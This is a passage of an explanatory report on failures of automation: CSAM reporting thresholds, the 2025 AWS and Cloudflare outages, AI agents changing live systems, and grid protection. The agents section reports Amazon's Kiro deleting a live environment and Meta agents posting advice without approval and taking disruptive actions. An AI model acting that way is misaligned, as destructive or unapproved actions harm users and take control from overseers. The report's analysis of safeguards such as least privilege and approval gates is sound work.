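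When EU law stopped platforms from scanning voluntarily in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Many reports repeat the same material, so this drop doesn't mean police missed 58% of the abuse. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique.

But sending more reports can also cause police to miss abuse. Suppose a task force receives 1,000 reports a month, 20 of which would lead police to a child in danger, and has time to investigate 100. If officers can't tell which reports are urgent, they will find two of the children on average. If platforms then lower their thresholds and send 2,000 reports, 30 of them urgent, officers will find an average of 1.5 children, even though the software has detected more abuse. If officers could rank the reports well enough to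 put half of the urgent ones in their first 100, they would find ten children before the change and fifteen after it.

A platform that counts only the abuse it reports will set its reporting threshold too low, because the police do the extra work. I think false reports are worth accepting when a person can rule them out quickly and without searching someone's whole digital life, but neither was true in Mark's case.

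### Marking, ranking and restoring

A company can already indicate on a report that an employee has viewed a file. Doing so consistently would spare police from seeking warrants for files that someone has already opened. Having staff view more files would save more time, but it would expose more employees to abuse images, and judges would review fewer searches. A record that an employee viewed a file also shouldn't count as proof of abuse, since it would have made Mark's photographs look more incriminating. A reviewer's note that a picture might be medical would have been more useful to the detective.

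Ranking reports depends on both NCMEC and the platforms. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025, about one in 400, and its software recognises files that analysts have already labelled so analysts can concentrate on new ones. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* recommends a massive increase in NCMEC's technical capacity. NCMEC is modernising its systems over several years to allow clearer reports, but companies largely choose what to include, so NCMEC supports a federal law that would require certain details.

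An account can stay closed even after police clear its owner. EFF criticised Google for refusing to restore Mark's account after police had found no crime. Google now allows two appeals in such cases, has a reviewer look at the second, and restores the account if either succeeds. That is an improvement, but the process can still fail. In 2023 a woman named Watkins spent more than a month trying to get her account back, and Google restored it a day after a reporter asked about it, according to NZ Herald. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Google locked an app developer out for months because a widely used research dataset he had uploaded contained abuse images he didn't know about.

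When police decide that no crime occurred, platforms could have someone with the police report review the case again. They might still keep the account closed for another reason, but they should have to state it. They could also preserve a suspended user's data and let police reach the user through a working contact address, which would have helped the San Francisco detective tell Mark that the case was closed.

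## Two cloud outages of 2025: Amazon's address records and Cloudflare's bot filter

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, databases and networks. Many hospitals, banks and governments run their services on it because that is usually cheaper and more reliable than maintaining their own machines. Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors, and the same kinds of organisation depend on it to load pages quickly and block attacks.

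In October 2025, AWS's software deleted the internet addresses of one of its own databases. A month later, Cloudflare sent its whole network a file that its traffic software couldn't load. Both failures came from ordinary automation rather than a learned model's judgment, although Cloudflare's file was meant for a machine-learning model. AWS's own explanation doesn't support some early speculation, reported in The Friday Deploy's *Demystifying the postmortem from Monday's AWS outage*, that "rogue AI" caused its outage.

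### How AWS emptied its own address record

The database, DynamoDB, stores data for AWS's customers and for many of AWS's other services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB's addresses belong to load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and they have to change whenever hardware fails or AWS adds capacity, so AWS automated the updates.

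AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each address and how much traffic each load balancer should get. The Enactor applies the plan to the DNS records. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate zones of the region so that if one failed, the others could continue.

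Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the addresses one by one, waiting and retrying if another Enactor was updating the same address. Late on 19 October, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region had to retry for an unusually long time. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force for DynamoDB's main address |
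|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than the last one and starts applying it | | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other addresses while the Planner writes 50 newer plans | Applies plan 150 to every address | 150 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and applies plan 100 | Starts deleting very old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 | None, so the record is empty |

The slow Enactor's check was correct when made, but out of date by the time the Enactor changed the record. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. The clean-up was usually harmless because nothing was using the old plans it deleted.

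The loss of the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three Enactors could apply a new plan. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one machine, but this fault blocked them all, so engineers had to restore the record by hand.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticises AWS for leaving out key details, such as why one Enactor slowed down and why the clean-up deleted records the way it did. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a conference talk, summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He described unusual delays in acquiring the locks that Enactors use to coordinate their updates. He also described a race among all three Enactors, whereas AWS's written summary mentions only two.

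### Twelve more hours of recovery

Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. But the disruption lasted about 14.5 hours, so more than four-fifths of it came after they corrected the original error.

| What failed | When (Pacific time) | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address record | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Restored it by hand |
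| Management of the physical servers | 11:48 p.m. to 5:28 a.m. | Limited new requests and restarted the management software |
| Network settings for new virtual servers | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | Reduced the load |
| Health checks on load balancers | From 5:30 a.m. | Turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. |

The second failure concerned EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, and as they failed and the leases ran out, AWS could no longer start new virtual servers on those machines. Virtual servers that were already running kept working.

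When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts expired before it could complete them, and the retries added to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Suppose the software can handle 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and 20,000 arrive together. It completes 5,000 in time. The other 15,000 expire and rejoin the queue as new requests, behind their own expired versions. If the software works through the expired ones first, that takes 15 minutes, and by then the new ones have expired too. Admitting 5,000 at a time would finish the job in 20 minutes.

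AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other measures, engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the software at 4:14 a.m., which cleared the queues.

By then the system had a backlog of network settings to deliver, so new virtual servers started without working connections. The automatic health check system used some of these servers before their connections were ready, so checks failed even when the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. The health check system removed healthy equipment from service, put it back after the next successful check, and then removed it again. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. The remaining equipment then had more traffic to carry, a danger that automatic disconnection also creates in power grids. The errors stopped when engineers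 turned the failover off.

Because of these later failures, people phoning companies that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, had to wait until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October for service to return, more than 28 hours after the outage began. Redshift's automation had tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired but could not start the replacements.

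Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but an account system was returning invalid responses, so the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if its responses failed, but had not planned for responses that arrived normally with wrong information.

### The file that crashed Cloudflare's traffic software

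Cloudflare's bot detector is a machine-learning model that scores each request on whether it seems to come from a person or from software. Customers can use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses to make predictions. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it rapidly to its entire network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

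At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers began changing the database's permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change was supposed to improve security and reliability by letting users see details of underlying tables they could already access indirectly. The query that generated the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying the database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterward, it also returned columns from the underlying tables, so the file contained many duplicate features.

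The traffic software had set aside memory for up to 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. The bad file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would suggest only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.) The software checked the limit, but the programmers had written the next step as if the check could never fail. When it failed, the program crashed and visitors saw error pages.

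The network kept failing and recovering, which confused the engineers. They were applying the permission change to the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already changed. Every five minutes, a new file could bring the network down or restore it. The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose because each file still went to the whole network at once.

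Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The company's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, coincidentally went down too, and some of the team took this as a sign that somebody was targeting both.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, also measured failures from about 11:30. Cloudflare did not stop distributing new files until 14:24, and most traffic recovered at 14:30, after engineers inserted an older file by hand. Engineers therefore spent nearly all of the three hours finding the cause and applying the fix.

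Cloudflare's own defences also slowed the repair. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing similar outages, says that security controls kept staff from the tools they needed and that some internal systems had failed too. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for blocking bots, which was also down. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30, much as the backlog of leases had overwhelmed AWS's software.

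### Real visitors scored as bots

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The bad file crashed the new version, while the old one kept traffic flowing but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marked it as coming from a bot. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore blocked human visitors too.

The zero appeared because the software had failed to generate proper scores, and the customers' rules then acted on it as if it were the model's judgment. Cloudflare reported "large numbers of false positives" but did not say how many people its customers had turned away. Customers who didn't use bot scores in their rules noticed nothing.

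Like a wrongful removal in moderation, this kind of failure is harder to spot than a crash because a wrongly blocked visitor looks like a correctly blocked bot, but it did less damage overall. At 13:05 engineers switched two struggling services to the older version. One of them checks people's identity before letting them into company applications.

A missing score would have been safer than a zero for customers whose rules ignored requests without a score, but it would also have let every bot through. A news site would probably accept that for a few hours, while a bank under attack from password-guessing software might prefer to block everyone. Cloudflare has said that some services will probably let customers choose between these options.

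### Comparing the remedies

AWS suspended the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, although only one region had failed. This was sensible because other regions used the same automation and could have hit the same race condition. AWS said it would fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. Suspension reliably prevents a repeat, but it can only be temporary because somebody still has to add capacity and direct traffic away from broken hardware.

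Cloudflare promised to check the files it generates as strictly as files from customers. It had trusted its own files more, although a mistake by its own engineers can reach every server. A similar check at AWS, to stop its software from leaving DynamoDB's main address empty, would have kept the old plan in place, and most customers could probably have kept connecting.

But a check helps only if the software responds safely when a file fails it. Cloudflare's software detected that the file was too large and then crashed. A safe default would have been to keep using the previous file or, if there wasn't one, to let traffic through without precise scores. Cloudflare concluded in its plan that better handling at either of two points would probably have prevented any impact on customers. At worst, the model would have lost its latest adjustments. A safe default was the best remedy for the November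 fault because it would have worked before anyone understood what was wrong.

Cloudflare already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else. It reversed a release automatically if a health measure worsened. Changes to settings and data files skipped this process and reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare planned to extend staged release to these changes. If it had sent the bad file to 1% of its traffic and withdrawn it after ten minutes, the file would have caused about 1/1,800 of the harm of a complete three-hour failure.

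Staged release also delays new defences against bots. Cloudflare decided that this was usually acceptable because updates rarely need to take effect almost instantly. Staged release would have done little for AWS, because the race condition was already present in software that had been running normally and appeared only when several events coincided. A new version with such a fault could pass every stage and fail months later.

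AWS also planned three measures to keep a failure from spreading. It would cap how much capacity a load balancer could remove after failed health checks (a form of circuit breaker), limit incoming work according to queue length, and test the procedure for recovering server leases. These measures would not have prevented the loss of DynamoDB's address record, but they could have shortened the twelve hours of disruption that followed.

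Cloudflare also wanted more global "kill switches", which quickly turn off a faulty feature. Such a switch can save a lot of time once engineers know which feature is at fault, but it would have saved little in November because they spent most of the outage identifying the feature. A switch that acts everywhere at once also carries the same risk as any other sudden change.

### The switch that caused an outage

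Cloudflare had not finished this work when it suffered two more outages.

| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An oversized feature file | Turning off a testing tool | A new clean-up task |
| Spread | Within minutes | Within seconds | Gradually, over 50 minutes |
| Reach | Most core traffic | 28% of web traffic | 25% of address blocks that customers had brought with them |
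| Time to main recovery | About 3 hours | 25 minutes | About 5 hours for the last customers |

In December, Cloudflare engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They gradually increased how much of each incoming request the filter could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off, expecting no effect on customers. They made this second change with the system that updates every server within seconds, according to Cloudflare's incident report (2025).

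They also followed the standard procedure for a kill switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on this type of rule, which runs a further set of rules. The switch correctly skipped that set. Later code still tried to read the set's results and failed because there were none. The bug had gone unnoticed for years.

The fault affected only customers who were on the old traffic software and used Cloudflare's standard set of rules. The new version, which had crashed in November, did not have this bug. Running both versions gave Cloudflare some accidental protection from correlated error, which it will lose once all customers are on the new one.

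### A safer process that deleted live addresses

Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove blocks by hand when customers asked. Cloudflare considered this risky and automated it as part of its repair programme. The new software was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the marker for pending deletion without a value. The server treated this as a request for every block, and the software began deleting them all.

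Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the software withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that rate, about 22 a minute, it would have withdrawn the rest in another two and a half hours. The engineer had time to intervene because the software worked gradually, but a circuit breaker set to trip at 100 withdrawals would have stopped it in under five minutes. Cloudflare has since planned a similar breaker to halt unusually fast or broad changes.

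Many customers could restore their addresses themselves through the dashboard. For about 300 blocks, though, the software had deleted both the announcements and the settings that linked the blocks to Cloudflare's products. Recovery was slow because engineers had to send those settings back to every machine. They finished at 23:03 UTC, five hours and seven minutes after the first withdrawals. Cloudflare gives the total as six hours and seven minutes, which does not match its own timeline.

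Cloudflare had tested the procedure a customer would follow, but not the case in which software made the changes on its own, and its test data was not realistic enough to reveal the mistake. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, notes that the engineers were trying to make a dangerous task safer. They had tried to limit the query, but the limit didn't work. Hochstein had first assumed that they had forgotten to limit it, an error he had seen several times in his career. The November query, by contrast, had no limit because it didn't specify a database.

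AWS's clean-up had also deleted something still in use. In both cases, a check immediately before each deletion could have caught the error, whether the list of items or the timing was wrong.

### What Cloudflare has finished

On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. Teams that handle customer traffic now release settings changes in stages, using a tool called Snapstone that monitors for problems and reverses bad changes. If the bot detector receives an unreadable file, it should keep using the old one or, failing that, let traffic through.

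Cloudflare has also prepared backup access to 18 key services so staff can reach their tools during an outage. More than 200 people practised using it in a drill on 7 April. New coding rules forbid the shortcut behind the November crash. AI tools check code against these rules and refer possible violations to people.

Cloudflare now operates one of its services for running customers' programs as several separate copies. One copy serves only free customers, who get changes first. This limits how many people a bad change can affect, but free customers bear more of the risk. Cloudflare updated the service more than 50 times in one week, so updates can still be frequent when they are released in stages.

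Cloudflare says the November file would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected the problem. This is plausible, but no later outage has clearly tested it. Cloudflare's list of post-mortems showed no new global outage as of mid-August 2026, but the list is weak evidence because it also omits the February outage. On 26 November 2026, the dashboard and some of the software interfaces customers use partly failed, while stored web pages and security filtering kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). This looks like an improvement on November 2025, when traffic and the dashboard failed together, but if the new fault began in the dashboard, it does not test whether a bad file could still stop traffic.

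Evidence about AWS's repairs is also limited. In July 2026, the DynamoDB outage was still the newest entry in AWS's list of public reports on major failures. The same region had a serious outage in May, but CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* attributes it to a cooling failure unrelated to address records.

### Depending on the same provider

Most customers still gain from using a large provider. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic. A three-hour outage every six years averages half an hour a year, and few small organisations could match that with their own equipment.

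But customers of one provider all lose service during the same three hours, so an outage may take down two competing pharmacies' websites and the bank people would have paid through. Axios (2025) reports that Cloudflare handles requests for "millions of websites". The sites that failed in November included DownDetector, which people use to check whether other sites are down. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* reports an analytics firm's preliminary estimate that the AWS outage caused up to $581 million in insured losses. The estimate excludes uninsured losses.

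Spreading a service across regions can help. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data elsewhere could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. But Redshift users in regions around the world couldn't run queries with one common type of login for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the software contact a system in Virginia every time.

A second provider offers more independence but costs money to keep ready, and switching in a hurry creates new risks. A company that routes traffic around Cloudflare may restore its website but lose the filter that was blocking attacks. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised workarounds, including who had approved their emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

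## AI agents that change live computer systems

The software behind the AWS and Cloudflare outages followed instructions that programmers had written in advance. When an engineer gives an AI agent built on a language model a goal, such as repairing a service, the agent picks the steps itself. Some companies now let agents do this on production systems, the live systems that customers use.

### What operating permissions add

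A coding assistant suggests code that a person can read and test before releasing it, but an agent with operating permissions runs commands itself. It can restart a server, change a setting or delete a database, often with immediate effect.

Cloud providers control these commands through roles. A role is a list of actions that any person or program holding it can take. The provider's software checks whether the role allows a command, but not whether the command is a good idea. An agent that mistakenly tries to delete a database will succeed only if its role allows deletion, so the role limits how much harm the agent's mistake can do.

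| What the agent may do | What a mistake can cause | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest code | A bug in a draft | Discard the draft |
| Read private data and post messages | Disclosure to the wrong people | Often impossible |
| Change one service's settings | An outage of that service | Restore the old settings |
| Delete anything in the account | Loss of services, data and any backups stored there | Rebuild from a copy kept elsewhere |

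Even a narrow permission can be dangerous. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, hackers tricked a Meta support bot into giving them Instagram accounts, and the only permission the bot needed was to replace an owner's email address on request.

### Kiro deletes an environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers their cloud spending. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

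An environment is the collection of servers, settings and connections that a program runs on. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments because that can be quicker than finding the fault. Deleting and rebuilding is a bad way to repair a system people are using, unless a replacement is already running. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper explained what Kiro was trying to fix or why recovery took so long.

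The damage was small. Amazon says the incident affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times reported that it affected parts of mainland China. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by The Standard, Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted. The October 2025 outage, which did not involve an AI agent, was far more serious.

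### User error or AI error

Amazon blames a misconfigured role. It told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

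In both accounts, the agent had too much access because its operator did. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion. But an incident like this also requires a bad decision, and a person with the same access might well have hesitated to delete a live environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would allow a comparison.

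Kiro's request for authorisation gives the operator a chance to refuse a plan. If the operator approves the plan without reading it closely, only the permissions attached to the operator's role still limit what Kiro can do to the system.

The two sides also dispute an earlier incident, which employees said involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but the company did not describe it.

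After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only afterwards casts doubt on the claim of simple user error. This objection is weak because a second reviewer can also catch human mistakes. A better criticism is that Amazon let agents inherit their operators' permissions without ensuring that the usual second approval applied.

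### Amazon's approval rules after the retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a single week in early March 2026. Internal documents reported by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV describe two outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q had contributed to the fault. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody released a change without using the formal documentation and approval process. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

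Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. If that was the 2 March outage, then the outage that lost more than fifty times as many orders did not involve AI.

An early version of a document for Amazon's review meeting blamed "GenAI-assisted changes" for part of a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, writes that this reference was deleted before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether Amazon was correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

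Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* draws a lesson about governing agents from the outages. They are an awkward example because, by Amazon's account, the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it. But Amazon also admits that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting the effect of a single change would have helped whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

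Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Before changing these systems, engineers had to have two people review their work and had to record the change in an internal approval tool. Software also checked changes against the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called these temporary measures "controlled friction".

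Reports differ on whether Amazon also made a rule specifically for AI. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, called the report inaccurate. The two-reviewer rule is consistent with that denial because it depends on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether the engineer used AI.

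A rule based on which system is being changed is also easier to enforce than one based on whether AI was used. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so a rule for AI-assisted changes would have depended on engineers reporting which changes involved AI. It also would not have covered mistakes made without AI on important systems.

The new rules would not necessarily have prevented either outage. Two reviewers can catch bad advice from an old wiki page only if one of them knows the page is out of date. On 5 March, somebody released the change without going through the existing approval process. Adding reviewers to that process helps only if the release software blocks changes that skip it.

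### Meta's agents and the rise in incidents

In March 2026 a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without waiting for approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed a large amount of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, according to Information Age. In *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

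On this account, the agent did not need permission to open the data because the employee who followed its advice had that permission. Restricting an agent's role therefore offers little protection when people with wider access carry out its suggestions. Meta concluded that engineers should stay sceptical of what agents tell them.

More evidence about Meta came from a Reuters investigation in August, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). It covered a plan to have agents do much of the company's daily work and to cut some teams by up to 60%. Reuters used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviewed more than 20 people, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026).

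Meta's infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems from AI-generated code as early as March. An internal post in April said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". TechSpot's summary of the investigation also reports that major technical and security incidents had risen 40% from the previous year, and that employees had spent 70% more time responding to them. Meta declined to comment on those figures.

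The April post is the most direct evidence that agents cause a different kind of mistake, although the summary includes no example or count of such actions. The 40% rise in incidents is harder to interpret. Over a year, changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, while new or improved features reaching users rose by 36%. If these figures cover comparable periods and systems, Meta had about 56% fewer incidents per code change than before, but about 3% more per feature.

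Incidents per code change may have fallen because agents split the same work into many more changes, not because they write safer code. Incidents per feature, which barely changed, is probably a fairer measure of what Meta got for the extra risk. But users experience the total number of incidents, and the average incident also took about 21% more staff time than a year earlier.

Layoffs and transfers could also have caused the increase. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May, and by the end of that month some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% through layoffs and transfers. Gergely reports that Meta moved engineers who knew critical systems well off their teams to prepare AI training data. He also argues that a team needs at least six engineers to cover alerts properly, but Meta was planning teams of three to five. Fewer people with less knowledge would take longer to fix incidents,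 even if agents had caused none of them.

The May layoffs could explain part of the 40% and 70% rises, depending on which months those figures cover, but not the warnings of March and April, which came earlier. The figures also combine technical faults with security incidents, so an increase in outside attacks could also have raised them. Meta could separate these causes by recording whether a person or an agent started each incident and comparing teams that used agents heavily with similar teams that didn't.

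### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States. Downdetector, a site where people report failures, logged 6.4 million US reports in a week, according to Fortune's *Outage* page.

The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The FAA's systems may have been more fragile because of their age. According to a commentary in Fortune, the agency already knew that 51 of its 138 systems were unsustainable.

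AI did play an indirect part. Runtime's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* reports that security staff expected a flood of software patches in late 2026, after the release of AI models that were very good at cybersecurity work. Installing patches in a hurry can break systems, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching. Releasing patches in stages makes such failures less likely, but it leaves some machines vulnerable for longer, while attackers may be using similar models to look for the same flaws.

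### Limiting what an agent can do

Engineers can limit the harm from an agent's mistakes without predicting what those mistakes will be. Most of the evidence for the usual methods comes from studying past incidents and working out what would have stopped them. Neither Amazon nor Meta has published incident rates for agents with and without these methods.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that investigates high spending, for example, can read billing records but not delete servers. Someone has to work out what each task needs, and the agent has to stop and ask when it encounters something unexpected. Engineers are tempted to avoid this delay by granting broad access at the start. Permissions that expire after an hour would at least keep an agent from holding them after the task ends. The Kiro incident is good evidence for least privilege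 because Amazon itself blames excessive access for it.

If a repair agent still needs the power to delete things, a company can require separate approval for actions that are hard to undo, which makes the approver a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The check works best if the cloud system enforces it, because an agent that misjudges a deletion may also misjudge whether to ask for approval. It also works best if the approver is not the engineer running the agent.

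Requiring approval only for irreversible actions saves a lot of time. Suppose a task takes an agent 200 steps, two of them irreversible, and each approval takes ten minutes. Approving every step would add more than 33 hours, while approving the two would add 20 minutes. Approvers would also read fewer requests, which may make them less likely to accept the agent's plan out of automation bias.

The outage of 5 March suggests that skipping approval is risky, but it doesn't show how many bad changes approval normally catches. Companies also have to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. Deleting a database is an obvious example. Changing who can see a file can also have irreversible effects, since Meta's engineers would still know anything they had read during those two hours, even after losing access.

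Tested backups make some deletions reversible. They need to be outside the agent's role so that it can't delete them too. Backups add little delay to everyday work, but they require storage and staff time, and a company that makes them hourly can still lose up to an hour of data. Testing matters because a complete copy may take a long time to restore. Kiro's plan included recreating the environment, and customers still faced a 13-hour interruption. Cloudflare likewise needed hours to restore the settings its clean-up software had deleted in February 2026.

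Companies can also limit how much an agent changes at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and lets an agent change 100 of them every ten minutes. If someone notices a bad change after half an hour, it has reached about 300 servers instead of all 10,000. The limit has to count changes over time, because otherwise an agent could split one large change into thousands of small ones. In February, an engineer stopped Cloudflare's gradual deletion of address blocks partway through, which is some evidence that such limits work.

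The same limit would make a correct change take nearly 17 hours to reach every server. That delay is acceptable for most updates but could be dangerous for an urgent security patch. A company could let a second person approve a faster release, but people would then be most likely to lift the limit when they had the least time to check the change.

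## Power grids: automatic disconnection and limits on learned controllers

A short circuit on a high-voltage power line must be cut off faster than a person could approve the disconnection, so grids use equipment that automatically disconnects lines, power stations and customers at limits engineers set in advance. In Virginia in July 2024, and in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, many of these devices triggered disconnections at nearly the same time. They were ordinary automation with fixed settings, and AI caused neither event, but the same problem could arise with learned models that control power equipment.

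### Voltage, frequency and protection

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Frequency is the number of times per second that alternating current completes a cycle, normally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. Generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is nearly the same across the grid. Frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less.

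Voltage differs from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less electricity is flowing.

Protective devices measure these quantities constantly. If one passes a set limit, the device opens a switch called a circuit breaker. On the Virginia line, each short circuit lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds before the protection cut it off. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light coming on. If an operator had to approve each disconnection, a huge current would keep flowing while the operator responded and could destroy equipment.

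The rest of the grid can usually make up for the loss of a single machine, so disconnecting is a good safe default unless hundreds of machines do it at once and the grid has to absorb the loss of all of them.

### Six voltage dips in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is normal practice because many faults are temporary, such as a branch touching a wire. The equipment made three attempts at each end of the line. Because the first attempts at the two ends coincided, they caused five more short circuits rather than six. The times in the table come from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation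 (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

During the dips, local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for about a third of a second in total. The line's protection worked correctly every time.

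The area has many data centres, which are sensitive to voltage. When the voltage dips, a battery takes over immediately, and the data centre usually returns to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff normally have to reconnect those sites by hand. Many data centres also had a control scheme that counted dips, which NERC (2025) calls "3 strikes you're out". Typically, after three dips within a minute, the data centre moved to backup power and stayed there until a person switched it back.

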